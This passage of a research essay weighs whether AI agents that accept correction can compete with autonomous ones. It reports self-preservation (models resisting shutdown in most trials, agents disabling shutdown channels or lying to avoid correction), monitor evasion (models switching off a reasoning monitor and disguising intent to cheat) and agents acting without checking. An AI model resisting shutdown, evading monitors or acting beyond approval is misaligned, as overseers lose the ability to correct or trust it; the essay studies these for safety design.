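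The table also makes the generous assumption that each correction affects 50 actions, however fast the agent works. If the owner takes 500 seconds to notice a mistake, an agent that spends 10 seconds on each action will take 50 more actions in that time, but an agent that spends one second will take 500. Two such corrections would make the faster agent's job take 2.9 times as long, not 37% longer. The formula also leaves out any time the owner spends watching for mistakes, and it assumes that the agent can redo the work, but a deposit paid to a fraudulent supplier may be impossible to recover.

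Not all of this is due to deference, however, because the uncorrected job is a fair standard only if it needed no correction. A rival that refused its owner's correction would finish in ten minutes, but the perishable goods would be at the wrong supplier. Its owner would have to pay someone to move them back or live with the result.

### Building a goal that accepts changes

The formula assumes that the agent is as good at its job as the autonomous rival. Thorstad doubts that an agent can accept correction without performing worse, arguing that technical solutions to the shutdown problem have imposed a high "safety tax" on performance. Hudson (2026), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, agrees that some earlier designs have this problem, but claims to have a method that makes nearly any goal corrigible without reducing the agent's performance. The paper was included in the 2026 programme of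 ICML, a leading machine-learning conference.

Hudson starts from a small grid in which an agent has to reach a target. Its path crosses a tile that may send a shutdown request, and a button elsewhere disables the tile. The designers want the agent to go straight to the target and shut down if asked, but the simple incentives in this example don't produce that behavior. An ordinary agent goes straight to the target and refuses the request. If the designers ban refusals, it makes a detour to press the button. If they reward it for shutting down, it may keep stepping back onto the tile until a request comes.

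The transformation changes the agent's reward in several steps:

1. The agent gets an option to refuse any change to its goal, at no cost. It then has no reason to spend effort on preventing changes in some other way.
2. For each action, the agent or its designers predict how well the original goal would turn out if the agent took that action and refused all changes.
3. The agent receives that prediction as its reward, whether or not it actually refuses.
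4. It receives a small bonus for choosing to accept changes.
5. It maximises only the immediate reward, which it receives when it selects an action and before it carries the action out.

In symbols, the reward for taking action a is

R = Q(a, refuse) + δ·[accept]

Q(a, refuse) is the predicted long-run score under the original goal if the agent takes action a and refuses changes. δ is the bonus, and the bracketed term is 1 if the agent accepts changes and 0 otherwise.

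In the shop example, the agent can send an honest report, give up 1 point to tell a lie that makes the owner less likely to press the button, or give up 1 point to do something alarming that makes her more likely to press it. Finishing the move is worth 100 points, and the bonus is worth 1.

| Choice | Reward if it refuses changes | Reward if it accepts them |
|---|---|---|
| Honest report | 100 | 101 |
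| Lying report | 99 | 100 |
| Alarming act | 99 | 100 |

The agent sends an honest report and accepts changes. The probability that the owner presses the button no longer affects the agent's calculation, because the agent makes every prediction as if it would refuse. Designers therefore no longer need to find a value for shutdown that is neither too low nor too high.

An agent that maximises only its immediate reward is myopic. This is less of a handicap than it sounds, because the immediate reward is itself a prediction about the long run. The shop's agent would still pay for a supplier contract that saves money next year, because the saving raises the prediction today. But it has no reason to protect its ability to pursue the goal next year.

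### What Hudson proves

Hudson's main theorem is that the transformed goal is corrigible and that, until the first request for a change, the agent can expect to score as well on the original goal as it would have without the transformation. Hudson also shows that, ignoring the effect of changes, no other corrigible goal does better by the original goal's standard. The agent has no incentive to avoid an interruption partway through an action, so the owner could stop a transfer of 40,000 customer records before it finished.

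The theorem depends on several assumptions. One is that the original goal is what Hudson calls basic, meaning it places no value on the agent having one goal or another. This excludes an AI whose goal is to keep its present goal forever. The performance result also requires that two agents with different goals cause the same outcomes when they take the same action. This would fail if, say, a supplier treated the shop's agent differently after learning that it accepts correction. Hudson expects such failures mostly to favour the corrigible agent, because people should be more willing to cooperate with it. That is less clear for partners who want a binding commitment from the agent.

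Refusing changes must also leave the agent's score unchanged, while every other way of preventing them must lower it at least slightly. If lying to the owner didn't lower the score, the honest and lying reports would tie at 101 and the agent might send either. If the lie also helped to finish the move, the agent would prefer to lie for that reason, not to avoid correction. Hudson accepts that an agent may prevent shutdown as an unintended side effect of something else, and that it may do a lot of damage before anyone asks it to stop.

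The result for helper programs gives weaker support to the claim that corrigibility doesn't reduce performance. Hudson extends the transformation so that the agent builds only corrigible helpers and successors, by subtracting a large penalty for building any other kind. Hudson again proves that there is no loss of performance, but only when performance is measured with the penalty already included. This measure leaves out what the shop's agent would lose by passing up a cheaper or quicker helper that didn't accept shutdown.

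Nayebi proves that no agent maximising a single reward over time can meet all five of Soares and colleagues' desiderata across a class of environments in which it can tamper with its reward and in which some disasters earn a positive reward. This doesn't contradict Hudson's result, because Nayebi's proof is about agents that give some weight to future rewards, and Hudson's myopic agent gives them none. Nayebi's solution makes the agent wait for a person. If myopia works in practice, developers could avoid that delay.

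The method may not work in practice, because the theorem describes an agent that perfectly maximises the transformed reward. In any large task, designers would have to train part of the network, called a critic, to estimate the predictions. Errors in those estimates would make the agent worse at its job, and the critic needs experience of what happens when the agent refuses changes. To provide it, Hudson suggests that the agent's choice to accept changes should take effect only with some probability, which falls as training goes on. Training the critic to predict accurately could also lead it to steer the agent towards actions whose results are easy to predict. Hudson's remedy is to make two critics compete, which would presumably add to the cost of training.

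Nobody can be sure that a network trained on a myopic reward will become myopic. Hudson thinks it reasonable to treat myopia as the default and to expect long-term goals only where something in training teaches them. But many of the most valuable jobs for agents are long, and a developer might get better results by training directly on the outcome of the whole job, which could teach the agent long-term goals. The method also requires developers to give an AI an easy way to refuse correction and then rely on training to keep the AI from using it.

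### Testing the transformation

Hudson tested the method in two grid worlds and on three language models. In the first grid, the agent had to cross two tiles that each triggered a shutdown attempt with 90% probability. One tile was a designated channel, a route that the agent's principal had approved for sending changes. The agent was supposed to obey that tile and disable the other. Hudson trained each version of the agent 64 times, with the same number of practice runs.

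| Version of the agent | Shut down through the designated channel | Pressed the button to disable that channel | Reached the target when that channel was already off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformed goal | 89% | 3% | 100% |
| Ordinary training | 6% | 11% | 98% |
| Large reward for shutting down | 9% | 11% | 98% |
| No option to refuse | 0% | 63% | 63% |

The first two columns come from runs with both tiles active, and the last from runs with only the undesignated tile active. Since the designated tile sent a request only 90% of the time, 89% is close to perfect obedience. The transformed agent was also at least as good as the others at reaching the target when no legitimate request could stop it. This is close to a fair test of goal-level deference, because both rivals had the same network and the same amount of practice.

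The last row shows the risk of forcing an agent to obey. When Hudson removed the agent's ability to refuse, the agent usually learned to disable the channel and often failed at its task.

In the second grid, the agent earned a reward for picking both ripe and unripe fruit. Picking unripe fruit under supervision usually triggered a request to switch to picking only ripe fruit. Where fruit was plentiful, the transformed agent accepted a change of goal in 98% of test runs and the ordinary agent in 5%. An agent given a large reward for accepting changes did so in 96% of runs where fruit was plentiful but 74% where it was scarce, while the transformed agent stayed at 95%. An agent that couldn't refuse learned to avoid the supervised fruit.

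These agents were tiny networks in worlds where Hudson could specify every channel and every reward. The language-model experiment is closer to real work but tests something weaker. Hudson gave three models (Kimi-K2.5, GPT-OSS-120B and GLM-5-Turbo) 64 programming problems with tests that no honest solution could pass. In the prompt, Hudson told them to cheat and warned that a monitor would read their reasoning and block their code if it detected that they intended to cheat.

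When the models could switch the monitor off, they did so 73% of the time on average. With a prompt describing the transformed goal, this fell to 1%. Attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from about 17% to almost nothing. They produced code that passed the tests 92% of the time, compared with 87% before, so leaving the monitor on didn't make them worse at the task.

But the new prompt told the models to act as though they would disable the monitor, "but without actually disabling the monitor". The fall from 73% to 1% may therefore show only that the models followed a plain instruction to leave the monitor alone. That is encouraging for Herd's view because it suggests an instruction can be enough, but it is weak evidence about the transformation. Hudson didn't train any language model on the transformed reward, but expects that doing so would make the behaviour more robust.

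### Do trained models accept an order to stop?

If ordinary instruction training already produced the right disposition, developers might not need anything like Hudson's method. Shutdown experiments give mixed evidence on whether it does. Thorstad describes the most comprehensive one, in which Schlatter and colleagues (2026) gave thirteen models a series of maths problems. Partway through, they told each model that its next request for a problem would run a script to shut it down. They counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems.

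OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, all from 2025, resisted shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. Thorstad calls them the three most capable models in the test. This is roughly what we would expect from Herd's coffee example, because the models were told to finish the problems and were not told to allow the shutdown.

Most of the resistance disappeared when the experimenters added an instruction about shutdown. Asking the models to comply reduced the rate of resistance to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that shutdown took priority over any other instruction reduced its rate to 2%. In a related test of three leading models, a team at Google DeepMind eliminated the resistance by explaining that the way to shut down was to keep asking for the next problem. The resistance also disappeared when the team told the models why they were being shut down,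 even though the reason was that a more capable system would replace them.

These results support Herd's idea of ranking shutdown above the task, and suggest that for many models this takes only a clear sentence in the prompt. It doesn't slow the agent or require a weaker model. But Grok 4 needed a much stronger instruction than the others, so a developer can't assume that the same sentence will work for every model. Even at a 2% failure rate, one stop order in fifty would fail, and reducing the rate further might take training and testing that a less careful rival would skip.

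Thorstad thinks the experiments give little support to fears of catastrophe, partly because they covered a single task in which resisting did no significant harm. That limitation also makes them weak evidence that accepting correction will sacrifice little. A model that stops working on maths problems gives up very little, and the tests don't show whether it would also accept an order to abandon a long, nearly finished job.

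## Approval that is predicted, or asked for only when it matters

The calculation of waiting time assumes that a person has to answer every time the agent needs a verdict on an action. An agent can avoid most of that waiting by predicting the person's verdict and acting on the prediction, or by asking about a few actions and taking the rest without asking.

### Acting on a predicted verdict

Christiano's essay *Approval directed agents* describes the approval-directed agent in more detail, calling it Arthur and its overseer Hugh. Arthur predicts the rating Hugh would give an action if he considered it at length. Hugh doesn't rate anything while Arthur works, so he can oversee many such agents at once.

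Christiano concedes that the quality of these decisions is limited by whichever of Arthur and Hugh is less capable. In chess, Arthur would play the moves that Hugh thinks are good, which may not be the best ones. Christiano answers that the hypothetical Hugh can be much more capable than the real one. This hypothetical Hugh can spend hours on a decision that Arthur makes in a moment, and can use powerful computers, assistants and hindsight. He can also judge very small steps, such as which line of a chess game to explore next. An agent built from many such steps could end up much smarter than Hugh.

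Arthur's choices also depend on how Hugh rates actions. Suppose Arthur is deciding whether to drive across a bridge, thinks there is a 1% chance that it will collapse, and believes that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh gives 1 to the best action and 0 to every other, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and a detour 0.01, so Arthur crosses. Suppose instead that Hugh gives 1 for a safe crossing, 0.9 for the detour and −100 for driving onto a bridge that collapses. (Christiano gives the example, but these three ratings are invented.) Crossing then has an expected rating of −0.01, so Arthur takes the detour. An agent could therefore predict its overseer perfectly and still be reckless if the ratings ignored how bad a mistake would be.

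*Human in the counterfactual loop*, an essay on the same idea, notes that if the predictor is strong, any failure comes either from a wrong prediction or from a mistake the person would have made too, which real approval wouldn't have prevented. To guard against wrong predictions, Christiano wants Hugh to make Arthur occasionally consult the real Hugh when the stakes are high, even if Arthur already knows the answer. Arthur would then also ask when it mistakenly thinks it knows.

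### What an overhead of 1% allows

When his critic predicted that act-based agents would lose to autonomous ones, Christiano replied that developers would ideally prepare the feedback in advance, so that the agent could run without a person. He wasn't sure that this was possible, or that it was necessary as long as developers could tolerate an oversight overhead of less than 1%.

In the shop's 6,000-second job, 1% of the time is 60 seconds, which is enough for the owner to approve one of the 600 actions. If the computing costs $50, 1% of the cost is 50 cents, which pays for four requests that each take her 15 seconds to read. Both budgets fall far short of action-level deference, which requires her to approve all 600 actions.

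The figure makes more sense as a budget for training. *AI control on cheap*, Christiano's fuller argument, uses people's judgement only to produce training data, so the finished agent can act immediately. To keep the training cheap as well, he suggests rewarding the agent with an easily measured score R, such as the money it earned, and consulting the overseer in only a small fraction ε of trials. In those trials the overseer gives a considered rating A, and the agent receives an additional reward of

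(A − R)/ε

On average the agent's reward is then exactly A, as if the overseer had rated every trial. Suppose the shop's agent gets an estimated score of 80 for an action that the owner would rate 60, and she checks one trial in a hundred. The agent receives 80 in 99 trials, and in the other a correction of −2,000 brings its reward to −1,920, so the average is 60. But such large, rare corrections make learning erratic. If the estimated score were only 2 points too high, the correction would be −200, so a more accurate estimate lets the developer consult people less often.

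If the agent practises a million actions at 10 seconds each, a 1% overhead allows time for about 1,667 one-minute ratings. Whether that is enough depends on how hard it is to learn what the owner wants beyond what the easily computed score already measures. Christiano argues that this difficulty has little to do with how hard the task is, so he hopes the extra work will stay fixed as the AI becomes more capable. His argument is informal, and he offers no experiments.

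He suspects society could cope if safe AI were 10% more expensive, or perhaps even twice as expensive, so he doesn't think success depends on reaching 1%. The looser standard would allow the two corrections that made the shop's job 19% longer, but not the approvals that made it seven times as long. A critic who expects one weakness to decide the competition would probably reject both standards.

### Byrnes's two objections

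In March 2026 the alignment researcher Steven Byrnes tried to keep the idea of approval-directed agents without the training methods that Christiano had proposed for them. He also described two difficulties, which he credits to a 2018 discussion by Abram Demski.

An agent that wants a high rating has a reason to deceive its overseer, because a successful deception earns a high rating later. If the agent instead uses the overseer's present judgement to choose among plans, it rejects the deception while it is still only a plan, because the overseer would object to it now. But this requires a verdict on every plan the agent considers, including the ones it never carries out. Byrnes points out that a person considers several plans a second on an ordinary day, and he expects that an AI would need billions or trillions of evaluations. Even if the shop's agent considered only 100 plans for each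 action, the owner would have to judge 60,000 plans, which is 1,000 hours of work at a minute each. So the agent has to use a learned model to predict her judgement, and the predictions may come to differ from what she would actually decide.

This is mainly a problem for safety, since the substitute runs at software speed and doesn't delay the agent. A search through many plans is likely to find ones that the substitute rates wrongly. If it badly overrates 1% of plans at random, a set of 100 will include at least one such plan 63% of the time, and the agent may choose it because of its inflated rating. The risk grows as the agent searches more plans.

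The second difficulty is that relying on predicted approval limits the AI to what the person understands. Byrnes imagines an AI that is inventing futuristic nanotechnology and wants to explore an idea that its supervisor has never heard of. A faithful model of the supervisor can't evaluate the idea either. This could make the AI less competitive even though it never waits for approval, because a rival could pursue ideas that nobody could have approved. The same limit may protect people, if the AI drops any plan that it predicts its supervisor couldn't understand. The limit would hardly matter in the shop, where the owner understands deposits and deliveries, but it could be decisive in drug or chip design.

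Christiano's extended Hugh, with his assistants and long hours of thought, is meant to remove this limit. Byrnes doubts that the proposed training methods could produce a very powerful AI. Another of Christiano's readers noted that even if the methods worked, an agent that has to imitate an overseer needing ten times its computing power might use much of its own on the imitation and test fewer candidate actions than a rival would.

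Byrnes still sees promise in the idea, because people seem to do something similar. Someone who takes pride in being honest, and admires a friend who values honesty, may refuse to deceive that friend even when certain of getting away with it, because they imagine the friend objecting as soon as they think of the plan. This suggests that a highly intelligent agent can be motivated by imagined approval. Byrnes says he doesn't know whether the idea leads to a safe design.

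### The off-switch game

If predictions are sometimes wrong, an agent could act on those it is sure of and take the doubtful ones to a person. This is selective approval. Much of the theory about it starts from a model by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, in which a robot is considering an action worth U to a human. The robot wants what is best for the human but is unsure what U is. It has three options:

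- act at once, bypassing the human, for a payoff of U
- propose the action and wait, after which the human either allows it, for U, or switches the robot off, for 0
- switch itself off, for 0

Suppose the shop's agent wants to pay a deposit. It thinks there is a 90% chance that this is worth $100 to the owner and a 10% chance that it loses her $500. Acting at once is worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 500, or $40, on average. If the agent waits and the owner can tell whether the deposit is a good one, she allows it if it is and blocks it if it isn't, so waiting is worth 0.9 × 100, or $90, on average.

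Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting is never worse than the alternatives if the human is rational, meaning that she allows an action exactly when it is good for her. It is strictly better whenever the robot thinks that the action might be good and might be bad. The gain from waiting, which they call Δ, is

Δ = min{ P(U > 0)·E[U | U > 0], P(U < 0)·E[−U | U < 0] }

The first term is how much more waiting is worth than switching off, and the second is how much more it is worth than acting at once. For the deposit, these are $90 and $50, so waiting is worth $50 more than the best alternative, acting at once. This $50 is the 10% chance of harm multiplied by the $500 loss.

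The gain falls to zero as the robot becomes certain about U, because it no longer learns anything from the human's answer. Like Nayebi's later version, the game gives the robot no option to act while leaving the off switch working, so it treats an agent that merely doesn't ask the same as one that escapes control.

### When answers are costly or mistaken

This game assumes that asking the human does not reduce the payoff. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, by Garber, Subramani and colleagues, credits Freedman and Gleave with showing in 2022 that the main results depend on this assumption. If getting an answer reduces the payoff by c, the agent should wait for one only when Δ is greater than c. Freedman and Gleave imagine a household robot that asks whether to shut off before it picks up a mug, rinses a plate or touches a couch cushion. The robot would rarely do anything unwelcome,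 but it would need so much attention that it would be nearly useless.

They also found a problem when the game lasts for many rounds. Suppose the robot can take an action worth −1 or one worth +1, and there are 100 rounds. It proposes the bad action first, and the human tells it to shut off. A robot that maximizes the total value will stay on, because it can propose the other action in the next round. Their remedy is to give the human another answer, "wait", which blocks the action without ending the job. Then the robot can infer from an order to shut off that nothing it might propose is worth doing. The owner likewise needs separate answers for refusing one deposit and for calling off the whole move.

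The human may also answer wrongly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not show the toddler a large off switch. Suppose the owner blocks bad deposits with probability d and wrongly blocks good ones with probability f. Waiting then gains 50d − 90f dollars over acting at once:

- If she blocks 80% of the bad deposits and 5% of the good ones, waiting gains $35.50.
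- If she is tired and blocks 30% of the bad ones and 20% of the good ones, waiting loses $3.

For a robot whose beliefs about U follow a normal distribution, with mean μ and standard deviation σ, they derive

Δ = σ²·E[π′] − |μ|·P(C)

Here π′ measures how much more likely the human is to allow an action as its value rises, and P(C) is the chance that she overrules the robot's best guess. The robot has more reason to wait for her decision when it is uncertain what she wants and her judgement is good. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) repeats the resulting warning that a robot has less incentive to let the human switch it off if it is too certain of what she wants and knows that she is irrational.

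Developers could try to make the robot less certain than the evidence warrants. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, greater uncertainty made the robot more willing to wait, but it produced less value once its uncertainty exceeded that level. The loss was steeper when the robot had more actions to choose from. This would make the robot less competitive no matter how quickly the human responds, and the effect may be worst for the most capable agents because they have the most options.

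### When each side knows something the other doesn't

Even a perfectly rational human may not be worth waiting for if the AI knows something she doesn't. In an example by Garber and colleagues, a person wants to delete some files. Her computer runs an old or a new operating system with equal probability, and only she knows which. The assistant writes code that works on one of the two, again with equal probability, and only the assistant knows which. These are the payoffs from running the code:

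| | Code for the old system | Code for the new system |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | +3 | −5 |
| New system | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the person's best strategy is to refuse on the old system and agree on the new one, which gives an average payoff of 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs old-system code at once and waits only when it has new-system code. Always waiting is therefore not the best policy, even though both sides want the same thing and neither makes mistakes.

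If the assistant can tell her everything it has observed, she can make every decision without any loss. But Garber and colleagues prove that the best assistant can wait less often when it can communicate a little than when it can't communicate at all. Giving the human more information can have the same effect. For the shop, this suggests that the agent should include all the relevant facts it has in a request, rather than just asking "May I delete these files?", though fuller requests take longer to read.

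### Learning when to ask

*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) extends the off-switch game to long jobs in which the AI and the human both learn from experience. At each step, the AI chooses whether to act or ask, and at the same time the human chooses whether to trust or oversee. The human can replace the action or shut the system down only if the AI asks and the human oversees. Overman and Bayati deliberately let nobody override an AI that acts without asking, to model settings where forced intervention is too burdensome or infeasible.

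Their main theorem concerns a single step at which the AI could act instead of asking. If the AI does better by acting, the human does no worse, provided two conditions hold. First, the game must be a Markov potential game, which means that whenever either player changes its own policy, its payoff changes by the same amount as a single function that both players share. Second, the human must not benefit from being asked in itself. The simplest way to satisfy both conditions is to give the two players the same reward, but then the theorem is nearly true by definition, because anything good for the AI is equally good for the human. In practice, it is hard to write a shared reward that includes everything the human cares about.

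In the experiments, this reward subtracts a large penalty for an unsafe action and small ones for asking and overseeing. In the first experiment, an agent learned an efficient route to a goal in a grid world, and Overman and Bayati then placed lava at three points along it. The overseer knew where the danger was but not how to reach the goal, and replaced bad moves with random safe ones. Within 2,500 rounds of training, unsafe moves fell from about 15% to zero, and the agent still reached the goal. But it asked at 28% of steps. At that rate, the shop's agent would make 169 requests and take 2.7 times as long as one that never asked.

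The second experiment used 144 scenarios in which an AI assistant has vague instructions, such as a request to place a first trade on a cryptocurrency exchange, with no mention of what to buy or how much. Two copies of a 30-billion-parameter language model learned separately, one in the role of the AI and the other in the role of the human. After training, the AI asked at 99.4% of risky steps and only 3.9% of safe ones.

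These figures are impressive, but a small rate of unnecessary questions adds up in a long job. Suppose 20 of the shop's 600 actions are risky. The agent would ask about nearly all of them and about 23 of the other 580, which would add 43 minutes to a 100-minute job. More than half of that delay would come from unnecessary questions. The experiment was also easier than real work. The designers had assigned each risky step a probability and severity of harm and used these to build the training reward, and the human was played by a model, which was always available and did not tire.

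### A rule for when to ask

A simple rule covers most of these considerations. Let q be the chance that an action does harm, L the loss that nobody could undo afterwards, d the chance that the reviewer would catch the problem, and c the cost of asking, including the delay. Without asking, the expected loss is q·L. With asking, it is q·(1 − d)·L + c. Asking is better when

q·d·L > c

The agent should ask for approval when the chance of harm, multiplied by the chance that the reviewer catches it and by the size of the irreversible loss, is greater than the loss from asking. The loss from asking includes the value of any good actions the reviewer blocks by mistake.

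Suppose the owner's 15 seconds of reading cost 12.5 cents and a minute's delay costs the shop $1. Then c is about $1.13. The other numbers in this table are also invented.

| Action | Chance of harm | Chance she catches it | Loss that can't be undone | Expected saving | Ask? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay a $10,000 deposit | 1% | 90% | $10,000 | $90 | Yes |
| Send customers' addresses to a supplier | 0.5% | 50% | $20,000 | $50 | Yes |
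| Cancel a standing order | 2% | 80% | $50 | $0.80 | No |
| Change a page customers can see | 3% | 90% | $5 | $0.14 | No |

L excludes losses that can be undone, because the owner can repair those later if the agent accepts correction. The page is the most likely of the four to go wrong, but she can have it changed back. Goal-level deference therefore makes many approvals unnecessary, and an agent that resisted correction would need more. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, likewise finds that handing over a decision is most valuable before an irreversible step. An agent that delays the handover may learn whether it needs help, but it also risks taking the irreversible step first.

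Approving only the risky actions could save a lot of money and time. In the earlier example, approving all 600 actions cost $75 in labour and saved $100 on average by catching a rare $10,000 mistake. If that mistake could only happen in ten large payments, approving those ten would save the same $100 for $1.25. The approvals would add ten minutes to the job, so an agent that takes 10 seconds per action would need 10% longer. At one second per action, the job would take twice as long, and at a tenth of a second, it would take 11 times as long. Selective approval makes the competitive disadvantage much smaller, but it still grows as the AI gets faster unless the number of risky actions falls.

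Competition also changes c. If a minute's delay cost the shop $200, an agent following the rule would pay the $10,000 deposit without asking. In a conflict, where delay may lose everything, the agent could ask for hardly any approvals, even for actions that nobody could reverse.

The cost of asking depends on what else the reviewer has to do. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) show this in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, using a model of several agents that share one reviewer. Each agent lacks a fact it needs, and can search the records for it, ask the reviewer, or continue with work that doesn't depend on it. They prove that no ranking computed for each agent separately gives the best order for answering questions, because each answer delays the others. They also show that an agent with other work to do may be better off asking early, since it can keep working until the answer comes. In 864 simulated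 cases, a policy that estimated how pairs of tasks delay each other had an average cost 18–31% lower than three standard rules for when to ask.

Their agents ask for information, which they may be able to find on their own. The shop's agent can search past orders to learn which delivery date the owner usually prefers, but the search can't give it permission to spend her money.

### Who sets the threshold

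Somebody has to estimate q, d, L and c. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a rule in which the designer makes most of these choices beforehand. The agent must go to a person if its chance of success is below a set level, if the action is on a list of irreversible ones, or if the cost exceeds a spending limit. The harness can enforce the list and the limit without relying on the model's judgement, but not the minimum chance of success if the model estimates that chance.

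Fixed lists are crude, since they treat an irreversible $3 purchase like an irreversible $10,000 one. Leaving the decision to the model carries a different risk, which is that it may act without checking when it shouldn't. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested ten models on 156 short scenarios about actions such as deleting files, sending messages and buying things, each labelled by three people. In the cases where most of the three would not have acted without checking, the models went ahead between 20% and 59% of the time.

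Pochampally also gave the models 48 of the scenarios as tasks to carry out with simulated tools. Every model asked less often when doing the task than when judging someone else's proposed action. For one model, the rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. A developer who tested only a model's stated judgement would therefore overestimate how often it asks in use.

The three people didn't agree on a threshold either. They all chose the same response in only 79 of the 156 scenarios, so a model can't learn a single correct threshold from their answers. An owner who has just lost money to a fraudulent supplier may reasonably want to be asked more questions than one who is in a hurry.

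Writing the threshold down seems better. When Pochampally gave three of the models an explicit policy, they followed it almost perfectly, with balanced accuracy between 97.3% and 100%. The owner could take less than a minute to tell her agent to ask before any payment above $500. However, she has to foresee which actions will matter, and the unfamiliar ones she fails to list may be those she would most want to be asked about.

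The person who sets the threshold may also not bear the loss. A company that sells agents gains customers if its product is fast, while the shop loses the deposit. If the agent leaks the customers' addresses, much of the harm falls on people who had no say in the threshold. A competitive market could therefore push thresholds too high even if every seller and buyer applied the rule correctly to their own losses.

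### Whether an agent that chooses when to ask still defers

If the owner requires approval for ten payments and the harness blocks each one until it is approved, the agent is under action-level deference for those ten payments only. An agent that decides which of its actions need approval isn't under action-level deference, however often it asks, because it can act without asking when it judges the risk to be low. Sending the requests to a second AI system wouldn't change this, since no person would have approved the action.

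Choosing well when to ask is not goal-level deference either. In the off-switch game, the robot lets the human stop it only while it expects her judgement to improve the outcome. Such a robot stops deferring once it is confident enough, even if its confidence is mistaken.

If the agent used the same calculation to decide whether to ask and whether to stop, one bad estimate could leave the owner unable to refuse a harmful payment or to halt the agent after she noticed it. A developer who lets the agent decide when to ask therefore has to make it accept orders to stop even when it is sure that the owner is wrong. If the agent asks for approval of only ten payments, the owner relies on it to obey such orders during the other 590 actions.

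## Costs that remain when only goals are open to correction

Goal-level deference avoids the delay of having people approve every action, but it may still put an agent at a disadvantage. Christiano's critic also expected dependence on people to be a weakness in cooperation and self-improvement, and an agent can be fast and still be bad at both. For example, a rival whose aims nobody can change could make promises that no owner will cancel, or hand its work to a program that nobody can stop.

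### Promises that an owner can cancel

Suppose a supplier offers the shop a better price if its agent promises to keep buying for a year. The supplier has to buy equipment to fill the orders, so it gains $1,000 if the shop keeps the promise and loses $4,000 if the owner tells her agent to cancel. (These numbers, like the others about the shop, are invented.) If there is a 10% chance that she cancels, the supplier's expected profit is 0.9 × $1,000 − 0.1 × $4,000 = $500. A rival that was certain to keep the same promise would be worth $1,000 to the supplier, so the shop would have to pay $500 more to compete. Above a 20% chance of cancellation, the supplier would expect to lose money.

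A reader raised the general problem in a comment on Christiano's 2017 essay on corrigibility. The reader hoped that AIs would cooperate better than people because they can be more transparent, but argued that if people can override any commitment an AI makes, other AIs can't trust that AI more than they trust its user.

Participants also discussed a "treaty AI", which enforces an agreement between two parties. Neither party can have the power to correct it, because that party could then order it to ignore a breach. One participant found a system that neither party can correct "a bit scary", and imagined letting a judiciary correct it. It would be acceptable for the judges to be slower and more expensive than the AI, because they wouldn't do the enforcing themselves. But the parties would still need to set up the judiciary, which raises the same questions about who controls it.

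The best reply in the exchange is that making binding agreements is a separate problem from delegating to an AI. If people have any way to bind themselves, they can do so before delegating to a corrigible AI. The shop's owner could sign a contract that makes her pay the supplier $5,000 if she cancels. The supplier would then make $1,000 whether or not she cancelled, so it wouldn't need to worry about her power over the agent. She could still correct the agent, but she would have to pay the supplier if she cancelled.

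This solves the shop's problem because a court would enforce the contract. It is less helpful between hostile states, or for deals that are too small or too quick for a lawsuit. There are other ways to make a promise credible without giving up control of the AI:

- The owner can put money in escrow, with a simple mechanism that releases it under fixed conditions. This ties up the money but leaves the AI open to correction.
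- The AI can refuse correction for the few seconds that a purchase takes. This is enough for a sale but not for a year of deliveries.
- The parties can agree that nobody may override the AI unless they all consent. But if the AI makes a mistake that benefits one of them, that party can block the correction.

AIs that nobody can correct might not need contracts. Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, compares them to companies, which can cooperate by trading or by merging. Companies that trade have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss some good deals because one side knows more than the other. A merger avoids some of these problems but makes it harder to ensure that the people running the company serve its owners. Dai suggests merging might be much more attractive for two AIs, which could create a third to act for both. *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*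 also predicts that AIs will coordinate more easily and on a larger scale than people can, for example by combining their utility functions.

An AI that must keep itself and its successors open to correction would have trouble joining such a merger. If its partner refuses correction, the merged AI can't satisfy both. If both accept correction but have different owners, the owners have to agree on who may correct the merged AI, which is the same problem the treaty AI raises.

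None of these discussions estimates how much business or power a corrigible AI would lose in this way. The loss may be small at first, because an AI that nobody can override isn't necessarily trustworthy. Its partners also need to know its aims, which developers can't yet reliably determine by inspecting the inside of a large neural network. The supplier might reasonably prefer a shop owner it can sue. But if people or AIs learn to verify each other's aims, AIs with fixed aims could become much better partners, and the disadvantage of being open to correction would grow.

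### Plans that people can see and undo

The owner's power to correct her agent is of little use if she can't tell something is going wrong, or if it is too late to repair the damage. Max Harms, whose proposal to make corrigibility an AI's only goal appealed to Herd, wants the agent itself to guard against both problems. Harms's agent prefers actions that are straightforward, visible, easy to abort or reverse, and understandable to a person who takes the time to think about them. It also looks for flaws in itself and reports them.

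Harms gives the example of an agent fetching coffee. The agent confirms that its principal wants a hot cup of black coffee. It then checks for itself that the cup won't burn anyone and that nobody will mind it taking the coffee, and fetches it. Only the confirmation takes any of the principal's time. The agent would take longer over a request to build a bioweapon, because it would repeatedly check that the principal understood the consequences, but it would eventually obey. Harms thinks this risk of misuse is probably the design's greatest flaw.

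The agent's preference for reversible actions could cost its owner money even if it never asked her anything. Suppose the new supplier offers the shop $3,000 off for signing a two-year contract that it can't cancel. The agent estimates a 10% chance that the supplier is unreliable, in which case the contract would lose the shop $20,000. Signing is worth 3,000 − 0.1 × 20,000, or $1,000, on average. A rival agent that only maximized expected profit would sign, while Harms's agent might choose a monthly contract at full price.

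The cautious choice is better if the agent has underestimated the risk. The two-year contract breaks even when the chance of an unreliable supplier is 15%, and at 20% it loses $1,000 on average, so even a fairly small error can make caution the better choice. Harms's proposal is meant for agents whose aims or judgement may be wrong, and those are the agents most likely to make such errors. But a rival with good judgement would keep the extra profit.

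The preference for understandable plans may be harder to reconcile with competition. An agent might earn the most by changing thousands of prices an hour in a pattern that no person could follow. Harms's agent would lean towards a simpler pricing rule, even if it earned less. The agent needs to show its plan only to the principal, however, not to competitors.

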